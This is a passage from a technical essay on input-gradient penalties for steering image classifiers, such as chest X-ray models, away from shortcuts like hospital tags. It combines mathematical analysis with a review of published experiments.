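A budget of zero causes a different failure if the constraint is squared. The violation $w_2^2$ is then positive for every finite $\lambda$, so the multiplier never stops rising, but it rises more and more slowly because the violation shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. With the step size of 5 used above, $\lambda$ is about 15 after 1,000 rounds and $w_2$ is still 0.03. After a million rounds, $\lambda$ is about 155 and $w_2$ is 0.003. Ramirez and colleagues describe this stall as a general problem for constraints that have no finite multiplier, and the augmented Lagrangian doesn't fix it. A small positive budget fixes it, and so does the unsquared norm. With the constraint $|w_2| \le 0$, the first update raises the multiplier to 5, well above the 1 that is needed, and $w_2$ is exactly zero from then on.

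A network may meet its budget only on the training images. Ramirez and colleagues point to a remedy by Cotter and colleagues, who update the weights on the training data and the multipliers on held-out data. If the network has flattened its response to the tag only at the training images, the held-out violation stays high and the multiplier keeps rising. This method suits our problem well because held-out X-rays from the same hospitals are good enough for measuring sensitivity.

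Another technique of Cotter and colleagues uses a different version of the constraint for each of the two updates. The weight update uses a smooth approximation, while the multiplier update uses the quantity the developer wants to limit. For the hospital tag, the weight step could penalise the masked gradient while the multiplier responds to the measured change in output when one token replaces another. This can fail on the steep S-shaped curve, where the gradient at the training points is already close to zero, so the multiplier would climb with almost no effect on the weights. A multiplier that rises while the penalty stays near zero would at least be a useful warning.

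Ramirez and colleagues accept that a fixed penalty may be preferable when nobody can name a meaningful budget. They also hypothesize, without claiming to have shown it, that a step size tuned on a small model will carry over to a larger one. None of their experiments limits an input gradient. For the hospital tag, the main argument for learning the multiplier is that a budget, unlike a good penalty weight, is measurable. If the aim is just to make the dependence on the tag as small as possible, a large fixed weight is simpler, and Ross and colleagues' experience suggests that its exact size isn't critical.

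### A multiplier for every image, or a function

Setting a separate limit for each image makes the loop harder to run. A data set of 50,000 X-rays needs 50,000 multipliers. With batches of 128, the network goes through about 390 weight updates between two visits to the same image, so the violation used to set that image's multiplier is out of date. If each multiplier changes once per epoch, it gets only 300 updates in 300 epochs, and the running example needed about 80 just to recover from a small overshoot. Random cropping or rotation adds noise because each visit measures the gradient on a different version of the image. The stored multipliers also don't apply to images outside the training set.

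Alternatively, a separate model can compute the multiplier from the input. Ramirez and colleagues point out that such a model has a fixed number of parameters regardless of the number of constraints, and can handle infinitely many. In the earlier example with two scanners, the correct multipliers were 0.9 and 4.5, so a function that distinguishes the scanners needs to learn only two values, and every image from a scanner helps update that scanner's multiplier. However, a smooth function may give a few unusual patients the same multiplier as patients with similar inputs, even though Boero and colleagues showed that rare inputs can need much larger ones.

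Slack variables approach the same problem from the other side. A slack is a non-negative amount that turns a limit into an equation:

$$\lVert g(x)\rVert^2 + s(x) = \varepsilon^2, \qquad s(x) \ge 0.$$

Training can then penalise the squared difference between the two sides. If each image had its own freely adjustable slack, the best choice would be the unused part of the budget, or zero for an image over budget. The penalty would then reduce to $\max(0, \lVert g(x)\rVert^2 - \varepsilon^2)^2$, which is zero within the budget and doesn't involve the slacks, so free slacks add nothing new. A neural slack variable is the output of a second network that takes $x$ as its input. Nearby images then get similar slacks, so the equation links the gradient at one image to the gradients around it.

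Wiedemann and colleagues developed the idea for their one-input networks with sign constraints, so their tests are weak evidence about how it would work on the 900 pixels under a token.

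## What does the penalty do to the features a network learns?

A network can lower its masked gradient by switching to the relevant coordinates, as the developer hopes. It can also do so by spreading the shortcut over more inputs, using another shortcut outside the mask, or becoming less sensitive to all inputs.

### Ridge regression on the chosen weights

For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the input gradient is $w$ at every point, so the squared penalty is $\lambda\sum_i m_i w_i^2$. This is ridge regression, the standard way of shrinking a linear model's weights, applied to the chosen weights alone. For squared error the solution is

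$$w = \big(\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] + \lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(m)\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[xy].$$

In the running example this gives $w_2 = 1/(1+2\lambda)$, as before, and $w_1 = \lambda/(1+2\lambda)$. As $\lambda$ increases, the weight on the shortcut falls and the weight on the real measurement rises from 0 towards 0.5, so the penalty redirects the model instead of just weakening it. The shortcut's share of the total weight, $1/(1+\lambda)$, falls gradually from 90% at $\lambda = 1/9$ to 10% at $\lambda = 9$, and the model mixes the two rules throughout this 81-fold range.

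Adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each chosen coordinate during training has the same effect, because it raises the average squared error by $\sigma^2\sum_i m_i w_i^2$, which is the ridge penalty with $\lambda = \sigma^2$.

### A hundred copies of the shortcut

Suppose the single shortcut is replaced with 100 identical copies of $x_2$, all inside the mask. A model that gives each copy a weight of 0.01 and the real measurement a weight of 0 has zero training error. The 2-norm of its masked gradient is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.01^2} = 0.1$, so it satisfies the same budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that previously limited $w_2$ to 0.1. But its output still depends only on the shortcut, and if all the copies change together when the model is used, the error is 2, the same as without a constraint. The multiplier can't be used to detect this problem, because it is zero whenever the training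 error is already zero and loosening the budget can't lower it.

A squared penalty favours this spreading. If the weights on $D$ copies add up to $s$, the sum of their squares is smallest, at $s^2/D$, when they are equal. The penalty on a given total reliance is therefore $D$ times smaller than with one copy, and the solution is $s = D/(D + 2\lambda)$.

| Copies of the shortcut | Total weight, $\lambda = 4.5$ | $\lambda = 45$ | $\lambda = 450$ |
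|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

If all 900 pixels of a hospital token carried the same signal, the token would need a penalty weight 900 times as large as a single pixel would. Limiting the 1-norm of the gradient avoids this problem, as does limiting the directional derivative along the direction that changes all 900 pixels together.

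Heo and colleagues prove a version of this result (their Proposition 1) for training with random noise on the chosen coordinates. In their set-up, $D$ chosen coordinates all equal $y$, and the only relevant coordinate equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. The fitted model gives each chosen coordinate a weight of $1/(D+K)$ and the relevant coordinate a weight of $K/(D+K)$. With $K = 1$ and $D = 100$, the chosen coordinates have a total weight of 0.99 and the relevant coordinate has a weight of 0.01.

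The proof makes some simplifications. It sets the noise variance to 1, treats all values of $y$ as equally likely in advance, and leaves out the loss on unaltered inputs, although the training method includes that loss. If $y$ has variance 1 and the noise has variance $\lambda$, the weights become

$$w_{\text{copy}} = \frac{1}{D + \lambda(1+K)}, \qquad w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{\lambda K}{D + \lambda(1+K)}.$$

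For $D = 100$ and $K = \lambda = 1$, the copies together get 0.98. Adding back the loss on unaltered inputs, with equal weight, halves the effective $\lambda$ and slightly strengthens the shortcut, so the conclusion still holds.

In a linear model, training with random noise is the same as a squared gradient penalty, so both have the weakness the proposition identifies, and raising $\lambda$ or the noise variance in proportion to $D$ fixes both. Heo and colleagues, however, present the proposition as a weakness of training on perturbed inputs and a reason to add a gradient penalty. The weakness does not arise if training uses the worst change in which each coordinate moves by at most a fixed amount, because this penalizes the 1-norm of the weights, which spreading weight across copies does not reduce.

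Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors*, criticise weight penalties on related grounds. They want models that use few features, and point out that a weight of $w$ on one feature incurs a larger 1-norm penalty than a weight of $w/(2p)$ on each of $p$ features. The comparison is uneven, since the second model's weights sum to only half as much. They instead penalise attributions, which are estimates of how much each input contributed to a prediction. Their attribution method, expected gradients, multiplies each input's difference from a reference value by the derivative, and averages the result over references drawn from the training data and points on the path between the reference and the input.

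This doesn't solve the problem of copies by itself. In a linear model the expected gradient of input $i$ is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, so squaring each attribution separately still reduces the penalty by the same factor of a hundred. Summing the attributions over the mask before squaring would remove that reduction.

### A proxy outside the mask

The second extension keeps one shortcut, $x_2 = y$, and adds an input that the developer has not marked. This proxy is $x_3 = y + u$, where the noise $u$ has variance 0.25 and is independent of everything else. Suppose the penalty works perfectly and $w_2 = 0$. The training error is then

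$$(1 - w_1 - w_3)^2 + w_1^2 + 0.25\,w_3^2,$$

and its minimum is at $w_1 = 1/6 \approx 0.17$ and $w_3 = 2/3 \approx 0.67$. Without the proxy, $w_1$ was 0.5. The proxy is less noisy than the real measurement, so the model gives it four times the weight.

If the proxy keeps its variance but becomes unrelated to $y$ when the model is used, the error is 1.28. Always guessing zero gives an error of 1, and the model without the proxy gives 0.5. The masked gradient is exactly zero throughout, so no measurement inside the mask would reveal the problem.

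The penalty causes the model to use the proxy. With $\lambda = 0$, the model uses only $x_2$, and $w_3$ is zero. As $\lambda$ rises, $w_2 = 1/(1+6\lambda)$ falls and $w_3 = 4\lambda/(1+6\lambda)$ rises. The proxy also makes the constraint easier to meet. Holding $w_2$ to 0.1 takes a multiplier of 1.5 with the proxy and 4.5 without it. A surprisingly small multiplier could therefore mean that the network has learned to use a substitute, or that the real measurement is good.

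Chest X-rays contain many possible proxies, since Zech and colleagues found that most individual regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital. With a mask over the token, the network can still use the other regions.

### One hidden unit

In a linear model the chosen and relevant weights are separate numbers. A neural network combines inputs in hidden units, and a penalty on one input can then affect the response to another. Take a single unit,

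$$f(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2).$$

Where the unit is active, its response to the relevant coordinate is $aw_1$ and its response to the chosen coordinate is $aw_2$. If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, half of them activate the unit whatever its weights, so the average penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}a^2w_2^2$. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a} = \lambda a w_2^2, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial w_2} = \lambda a^2 w_2, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial w_1} = 0.$$

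Gradient descent on the penalty shrinks both $a$ and $w_2$, and $a$ multiplies the unit's whole contribution. Starting from $a = w_1 = w_2 = 1$ with $\lambda = 1$, a step of size 0.1 lowers both $a$ and $w_2$ to 0.9. The response to the tag falls from 1 to 0.81, and the response to the real measurement falls from 1 to 0.9.

If small steps on the penalty continue, $a^2 - w_2^2$ stays constant, because the two derivatives satisfy $a\,\partial_a = w_2\,\partial_{w_2}$. The outcome depends on which weight was larger at the start:

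- With $a = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, the tag's weight $w_2$ goes to zero and $a$ settles at 0.87. The unit keeps 87% of its response to the real measurement.
- With $a = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 1$, the output weight $a$ goes to zero and $w_2$ settles at 0.87. The unit no longer contributes anything, so the network loses its response to both inputs.

This calculation leaves out the ordinary loss, which counteracts the penalty's effect. Doubling $a$ and halving $w_1$ and $w_2$ leaves the function unchanged, so for positive $a$ the loss and the penalty depend only on the products $aw_1$ and $aw_2$. The best solution need not lose any useful response to $x_1$, because $w_1$ can grow to make up for a smaller $a$. The damage comes from how the weights change during training, and whether the loss reverses it depends on the penalty's strength and the length of training.

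With several hidden units, the penalty acts on the sum of their contributions, $G = \sum_j a_jw_{2j}$, taken over the units active for a given input. The derivative of $G^2$ with respect to $a_j$ is $2Gw_{2j}$. The penalty therefore weakens units whose contribution has the same sign as $G$, strengthens those whose contribution has the opposite sign, and leaves $a_j$ unchanged when $w_{2j} = 0$. It can remove the network's dependence on the tag by favouring units that don't depend on it, or by making the contributions of units that do cancel out.

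There is some evidence that real networks lose useful sensitivity. Heo and colleagues observed that the penalty smooths the whole model when the importance scores are not normalised, because reducing the gradient everywhere also reduces it inside the mask. They also measured a weaker response to relevant pixels in a test with artificial shortcuts.

### From gradients to first-layer weights

Research on feature learning offers a way to connect the penalty to what the first layer detects. Let $W$ be the matrix of first-layer weights, with one row per hidden unit and one column per input. The $i$th diagonal entry of $W^\top W$ is the sum of the squared weights on input $i$. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is

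$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x f\,(\nabla_x f)^\top\big],$$

and its $i$th diagonal entry is the average squared derivative with respect to input $i$. The squared gradient penalty is therefore exactly $\lambda\sum_i m_iG_{ii}$, the part of the AGOP's diagonal that lies inside the mask.

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposes that training makes these two matrices similar. Its hypothesis, called the neural feature ansatz, is that $W^\top W$ is proportional to $G^\alpha$ for some positive power $\alpha$. If this held exactly, a masked gradient of zero would force the first-layer weights on the chosen coordinates to zero too. When $G_{ii} = 0$, the derivative with respect to input $i$ is zero on essentially every example, so the $i$th row and column of $G$ are zero, and they stay zero in any positive power of $G$.

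In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) prove the ansatz for linear networks of $L$ layers, with $\alpha = 1/L$. They assume gradient descent with vanishingly small steps and a balanced start, in which successive layers match in size. A two-layer linear network has the form $f(x) = a^\top Wx$. Balance means $WW^\top = aa^\top$, which forces $W = au^\top$ for some unit vector $u$. Then $W^\top W = \lVert a\rVert^2uu^\top$. The input gradient is $W^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2u$, so $G = \lVert a\rVert^4uu^\top$, and its square root is $W^\top W$. For unbalanced starts, Tansley and colleagues prove that the relation emerges during training if there is weight decay.

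The balanced result also holds for a masked penalty. Small gradient steps preserve balance whenever the objective depends only on the product of the layers, and in a linear network the input gradient is that product. So in this setting the penalty does remove the tag from the first layer.

For nonlinear networks, the relationship between $W^\top W$ and $G$ is only a correlation. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* reports a correlation above 0.97 on four tasks using celebrity photographs. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that the similarity is typically high but below 1, and varies with the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, trace the correlation to an alignment within each layer. By the chain rule, $G = W^\top KW$, where $K$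 is the average outer product of the output's derivatives with respect to the hidden units' inputs. $W^\top W$ and $G$ are similar when the structure of $W$ lines up with that of $K$.

A masked penalty could break this alignment. For example, two hidden units could have the same incoming weights, including a large weight on the tag, and output weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions to the output cancel, so they add nothing to the AGOP, but both still add to $W^\top W$. Tansley and colleagues also give counterexamples for some nonlinear networks, even ones that fit the training data arbitrarily well. A correlation over the whole matrix also depends mostly on its largest entries, and a successful penalty makes the masked entries small, so those entries could still match poorly when the correlation is 0.97. For nonlinear networks, it is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that the penalty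 shrinks first-layer weights on the tag, especially with weight decay to remove weights that serve no purpose.

### Making a network switch rules

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on three problems with built-in ambiguity, using a small network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units.

The first dataset, Toy Color, contains 5-by-5-pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class neither is true, so either rule alone classifies every image correctly. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule at every restart. When the researchers penalised the gradient on the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead.

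To track the switch, they counted the large gradient entries (at least 0.67 times the largest) on 1,000 test images. Almost all of them lay in the corners or the top row at every stage. As they raised the penalty weight or the number of images with masks, the entries moved gradually from one region to the other, and the network used a hybrid of the two rules over a wide range of settings, as we would expect from the linear example. To switch rules, the network needed masks on about 5% of the images, or on only 50 images (0.2%) when every batch included some masked images.

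The network also needed more data to learn one rule than the other. When Ross and colleagues penalised every pixel except the corners, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. Penalising the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. The researchers suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn, since three pixels can take different colours in 24 ways while four corners can match in only 4. If a mask removes an easy shortcut, the network may therefore need more data to learn the intended rule.

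Each of the 100 examples in the Iris-Cancer data set combines 4 measurements of a flower with 30 measurements from an unrelated breast-cancer data set, and both sets of measurements predict the label. Without the penalty, accuracy averaged 92% across 350 random splits into training and test data, but it fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. With a penalty on those four inputs, accuracy was almost exactly the same whether or not the test data included them. The penalty worked, but it wasn't needed here because deleting the four known columns would have been easier.

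Decoy MNIST is a better test because the shortcut, a 4 by 4 grey patch, is in a random corner of each handwritten digit's image. The patch's brightness is $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$ in the training set and random in the test set.

| Training | Test images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits, no penalty | Ordinary digits | 96% |
| Digits with patches, no penalty | Random patches | 55% |
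| Digits with patches, penalty on the patches | Random patches | About 96% |

The unpenalised network reached 99.6% accuracy on its training images and 55% on the test. Guessing would give about 10%, so the network had learned something about the digits' shapes as well as the patch. The patch amounts to 16 copies of one shortcut, which reduces the penalty for relying on it, but the penalty weight of 1,000 was evidently large enough to compensate.

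The accuracy figures are better evidence than the gradient maps. Training minimised the gradient on the patch, so a map that is blank there shows only that the optimisation worked. Randomising the patch tests whether the prediction still depends on it. However, all three shortcuts were artificial, and each mask covered its shortcut completely. None of the problems had a known proxy outside the mask, and such a proxy caused the trouble in the linear example.

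### Finding rules without a mask

Researchers can use the same penalty to find networks that rely on different inputs, even when nobody knows which inputs to mark. Ross and colleagues train a network normally and, for each example, mark every input whose gradient is at least 0.67 times the largest, which usually selects 2 to 5% of the inputs. They then train a new network with a penalty on the marked inputs, add the inputs where its gradients are large to the marked set, and repeat. They stop when accuracy falls or the gradients no longer change. An expert can then choose among the networks.

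On Toy Color, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected with only two rules to learn. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to match the accuracy of the network trained without patches, although some networks relied on the patches again by the last repetition. On Iris-Cancer, later networks did worse on the training data and better on the test without flower measurements. Results were less clear on a fourth problem, distinguishing messages in a Christian newsgroup from those in an atheist one. The most influential words changed from one network to the next and training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

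Stopping when accuracy falls is risky. In the linear example with a proxy, the first model uses $x_2$ and has a training error of 0. The second relies mainly on $x_3$, with an error of 0.17, and the third uses only $x_1$, with an error of 0.5. The developer wants the third model, but it fits the training data worst, so a strict stopping rule would discard it.

Ross describes another failure. Suppose one class lies in the upper right of a plane and the other in the lower left. Either coordinate alone separates them, but the first network tends to learn a diagonal boundary that uses both. Both coordinates then enter the mask, and the next network has a penalty on all its inputs and no alternative to move to. His remedy is to train the networks together and penalise the squared cosine similarity between their input gradients,

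$$\frac{(v\cdot w)^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2\,\lVert w\rVert^2 + 10^{-6}},$$

where $v$ and $w$ are the gradients of two networks at the same input. This is zero when the gradients are at right angles, and in the example it produced one vertical boundary and one horizontal one.

### Penalising every input

With a mask that covers every input, the penalty becomes a form of smoothing. In the running example, ridge regression on both weights gives

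$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

which is below 1 for every $\lambda$. The shortcut always keeps the larger weight, so this penalty cannot make the model switch rules. It can still help by shrinking both weights. The error once the shortcut stops working falls from 2 to about 0.77 at the best $\lambda$, compared with 0.5 for a strong penalty on the shortcut alone.

Most early work on such penalties aimed at adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network err. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on images of digits, house numbers and letters. Their main attack added a small multiple of the sign of the loss gradient to each pixel in a single step. Penalised networks did well against examples made to fool other networks, and at larger perturbations they generally outperformed adversarial training, which trains a network on such examples.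 Against attacks made with access to their own weights, they did better than undefended networks, but Ross reports that their accuracy fell faster than that of adversarially trained ones. Combining the penalty with adversarial training worked best on house numbers. The single-step attack is weak by later standards, so these results are little evidence of how well the penalty protects against determined attackers.

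They also reported that the penalised networks fail differently. Altered images that fooled these networks fooled all the others too, and often looked like the digit the network mistook them for. Eleven people looked at such images and named the digits they considered most plausible. In the table, a mistake counts as reasonable if a person found the network's answer plausible or could not recognise any digit.

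| Measure | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Network with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fooled, MNIST | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| People fooled, house numbers | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| Mistake reasonable, MNIST | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| Mistake reasonable, house numbers | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

A distilled network learns from the softened predictions of an earlier copy of itself. The differences in unreasonable mistakes between ordinary and penalised networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The study also did not include adversarially trained networks.

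Maps of the input gradient also looked smoother and more intuitive, though Ross and Doshi-Velez make no quantitative claim about this. Srinivas gives a possible reason in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*. Two models can agree on infinitely many predictions and still have very different gradients, so ordinary training leaves the gradients largely arbitrary, while a smoothness constraint rules out much of the variation. A reader of the post replied that the models disagree mainly on inputs nobody cares about, such as images unlike any real photograph. An input with a swapped hospital tag may also be absent from the training data, but the developer does care about it.

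A network can have a smoother gradient map and still use irrelevant inputs. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, tested this on BlockMNIST, where each digit has a meaningless block above or below it. They measured how much of the prediction an attribution method assigned to the block, which they call leakage.

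| Training | Leakage | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12% | 0.00% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 3.461 | 94.56% | 21.14% |
| Adversarial, repeated steps | 2.313 | 98.97% | 28.05% |
| Marginal-density penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% | 29.36% |

The attack in the last column takes 20 gradient steps and limits the change to each pixel. The input-gradient penalty gave some protection but lowered leakage by only 5% and reduced accuracy by more than four points. However, the block is the same for every digit, so it can't predict the label and is not a shortcut.

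Yang, Akhtar and colleagues explain the result by reading a classifier's logits $z_i$ as an unnormalised probability density over images. The gradient of $z_i$ is then the gradient of the log-density for class $i$. They argue that penalising it for one class leaves the network free to respond to irrelevant features through the others. They instead penalise the gradient of the overall log-density,

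$$\nabla_x\log\sum_i e^{z_i(x)} = \sum_i p_i(x)\,\nabla_x z_i(x),$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$. As an explanation this has a gap. Subtracting $\log\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}$ from every logit makes the new penalty exactly zero and leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The penalty's minimum therefore doesn't require the network to ignore anything, and the lower leakage must come from how training gets there. The paper also defines attributions in terms of logits, so the leakage score itself may respond to such shifts. Adversarial training reduced leakage almost as much, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

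The same study included two problems with real shortcuts. In CelebA-Hair, the network has to recognise blond hair in photographs where most blond people are women. In Waterbirds, it has to classify birds that mostly appear against a matching background of land or water. The usual measure is accuracy on the group the network classifies worst, such as blond men. With the input-gradient penalty, this worst-group accuracy rose from 49.9% to 82.7% on CelebA-Hair and fell from 62.9% to 58.2% on Waterbirds. Overall accuracy fell by two to three points on both.

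The hundred-copies calculation suggests why the results might differ. Suppose $D_1$ pixels carry the relevant signal with noise variance $v_1$, and $D_2$ pixels carry the shortcut with noise variance $v_2$, where the noise is the same in every copy of a signal. A squared penalty on all inputs then leads to total weights $s_1$ and $s_2$ with

$$\frac{s_2}{s_1} = \frac{v_1 + \lambda/D_1}{v_2 + \lambda/D_2}.$$

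Without a penalty, the ratio is $v_1/v_2$, so the model relies more on the less noisy signal. As $\lambda$ grows, the ratio approaches $D_2/D_1$, and the model relies more on whichever signal covers more pixels. The background in Waterbirds usually covers more of the image than the bird, while hair covers a large part of a portrait. These differences in size fit the two results, but other explanations would too. A direct test would vary the size of the shortcut while keeping its reliability fixed.

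## Why can the gradient be small while the network still depends on the input?

A gradient penalty acts only at the inputs where training computes it, and the output is free to change anywhere else. Take a shortcut $x_2$ that equals the label and is either 0 or 1 in every training example. Two ReLU units are enough to build the function

$$g(x_2) = 5\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.6)\big].$$

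Below 0.4 both units output zero. Between 0.4 and 0.6 only the first is active, so $g$ rises from 0 to 1 with slope 5. Above 0.6 the two slopes cancel and $g$ stays at 1. The output equals the shortcut at both values that occur in training, yet its derivative there is exactly zero.

No penalty weight can fix this. The function has zero training loss and zero penalty, so the penalised objective is zero, its lowest possible value, for every $\lambda$. A model that ignores $x_2$ and relies on a noisy measurement has a positive loss, so its objective is always higher. The derivative of the squared penalty with respect to the weights is also zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. In primal-dual training, the network satisfies the constraint even with a budget of zero, so the multiplier never rises.

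It is less clear how often training produces such a function. The penalty can produce one by pushing smooth units towards the flat part of their curve, as in the earlier tanh example.

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves more generally that any two-class classifier has a counterpart that gives every input the same label but has arbitrarily different gradients, except in an arbitrarily thin region around the decision boundary. If we choose gradients of zero, a classifier that relies entirely on the hospital tag has a counterpart with the same labels and almost no penalty. The probabilities may differ, though, because the theorem preserves only the labels.

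### What smoothness buys

The function $g$ escapes the penalty because its slope jumps from 0 to 5 and back. A limit on how fast the slope can change rules this out. Let $h(t)$ be the output as the chosen coordinate moves from 0 to 1, with zero slope at both ends and a second derivative of size at most $H$. Starting from zero, the slope can reach at most $Ht$ at the point $t$. It also has to return to zero by $t = 1$, so it can't exceed $H(1-t)$ either. Therefore

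$$|h(1) - h(0)| \le \int_0^1 H\min(t, 1-t)\,dt = \frac{H}{4}.$$

The output changes by the maximum amount, $H/4$, when the slope increases at rate $H$ to the midpoint and then decreases at the same rate. Changing the output from 0 to 1 therefore requires a second derivative of at least 4 somewhere. If the slopes at the ends are at most $\varepsilon$ instead of zero, the limit becomes $\varepsilon + H/4$.

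Over a range of length $L$ the limit is $HL^2/4$, so it falls quickly as the training values get closer together. This may partly explain why the penalty worked on Decoy MNIST, where the grey patch had ten brightness levels 25 apart on a scale of 255. A network could be flat at all ten levels and still change its output by 1 between neighbouring levels, but this would take a second derivative of at least 416, because the levels are only 0.098 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

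Hospital tokens are a harder case because the slope is zero at both ends only if training included the same X-ray with each hospital's token, and normally it included just one. When the slope is zero at only one end, the limit on the change in output doubles to $HL^2/2$, where $L$ is now the Euclidean length of the change in input and $H$ limits the second derivative along it. If all 900 pixels of a token change by 1, then $L^2 = 900$, and guaranteeing that the output changes by less than 0.05 requires $H$ to be below about 0.00011.

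Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, use a similar expansion to argue for penalising the largest masked gradient in a neighbourhood of each training input, instead of the gradient at the input itself. Their argument infers a limit on the second derivative from a limit on the first, which isn't valid in general. For example, the slope of $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ never exceeds 10, but its second derivative reaches 100,000. Their conclusion still holds, because the mean value theorem alone shows that limiting the gradient throughout the neighbourhood limits how much the output can change there. How much this helps depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For $g$, the neighbourhood has to extend more than 0.4 from the training values to reach the step.

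### A theorem about Gaussian processes

Heo and colleagues argue that a gradient penalty protects against larger changes only if the whole model is very smooth. Their Theorem 1 concerns a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that, once conditioned on data, gives an average prediction at every input. There are two inputs, with $x_2$ as the shortcut, and the covariance between the outputs at two inputs is the squared-exponential kernel

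$$k(x, \tilde x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{(x_1 - \tilde x_1)^2}{2\theta_1^2} - \frac{(x_2 - \tilde x_2)^2}{2\theta_2^2}\Big).$$

The length scale $\theta_i$ sets how far the input must move along coordinate $i$ before the output can change much. Each training point supplies its label and the observation that the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is zero there. The process can use derivatives the same way it uses labels because differentiation is linear.

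One training example is enough to show the effect. Suppose it has $x_2 = 0$, label 1 and slope 0, and hold $x_1$ fixed. The average prediction is then $\exp(-x_2^2/2\theta_2^2)$. It is flat at the training point for every length scale, but the output at $x_2 = 1$ varies a great deal:

| Length scale $\theta_2$ | Change in output from $x_2 = 0$ to $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
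| 10 | 0.005 |

The largest second derivative is $1/\theta_2^2$. At $\theta_2 = 1$, this limits the change to 0.5 when the gradient is zero at one end, not far above the actual change of 0.39.

Heo and colleagues don't fix the length scales. They give each $1/\theta_i^2$ a Gamma distribution with mean $\alpha/\beta$, average the prediction over it, and derive

$$f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

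where $\Theta$ hides constants. They conclude that the output can be insensitive to the shortcut only if $\alpha/\beta$ is very small, which means long length scales and a very smooth function.

The proof is weaker than this suggests. It assumes that $\delta$ is small compared with the distance from $x_2$ to every training point. It also averages over the length scales while holding fixed a set of coefficients that depend on them. As stated, the bound can't hold far from the data, because its right-hand side keeps growing while the fitted function returns to zero. The example with one training point supports the same qualitative conclusion without these approximations.

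A long length scale for $x_2$ and a short one for $x_1$ would solve the problem without smoothing the useful input. Heo and colleagues reply that deep networks have no separate parameters for each input dimension, so a developer can only smooth the network in every input at once, for example with weight decay. This is a fair point about a tag that moves around the image, but it is less convincing for an asthma column in a table, because the developer can apply extra weight decay to the first-layer weights on that column.

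### The curved boundary

To test the idea, Heo and colleagues trained a three-layer network on points in a plane, with the vertical coordinate as the shortcut. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary was nearly vertical at every training point, as the penalty requires. It curved between those points, so changing only a new point's shortcut coordinate could change its class. Adding weight decay with a strength of 1 straightened the boundary.

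This illustrates the mechanism well, but only for one small problem. Neither it nor the theorem shows that trained networks generally need heavy smoothing. The theorem describes an average over functions with exact zero slopes, whereas gradient descent on a penalised loss selects a single function in ways the theorem doesn't model. Ross and colleagues' penalty restored accuracy on Decoy MNIST with a weight decay of only 0.0001.

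Heo and colleagues also state a version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They claim that if the masked gradient is zero at every training point, the change in output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights times the size of the change in input. But their proof relies on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives only an upper limit. Small weights keep the change in output small, but it can also be small when the weights are large. For example, if a network has huge weights on the lungs and none on the tag, changing the tag doesn't change its output.

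Smoothing also cannot remove dependence that the labels require. If two training examples differ only in the tag and have different labels, a noise-free Gaussian process fits both labels at every length scale. A smoothness penalty helps only if the training objective allows some error or the model can use a relevant coordinate instead of the tag.

### Large gradients on unused inputs

The gradient can also be large for inputs that barely affect the network's predictions. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built the BlockMNIST images mentioned earlier, in which a handwritten 0 or 1 sits above or below a meaningless block. Ordinary networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the meaningless block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet their input gradients were large on both halves of the image.

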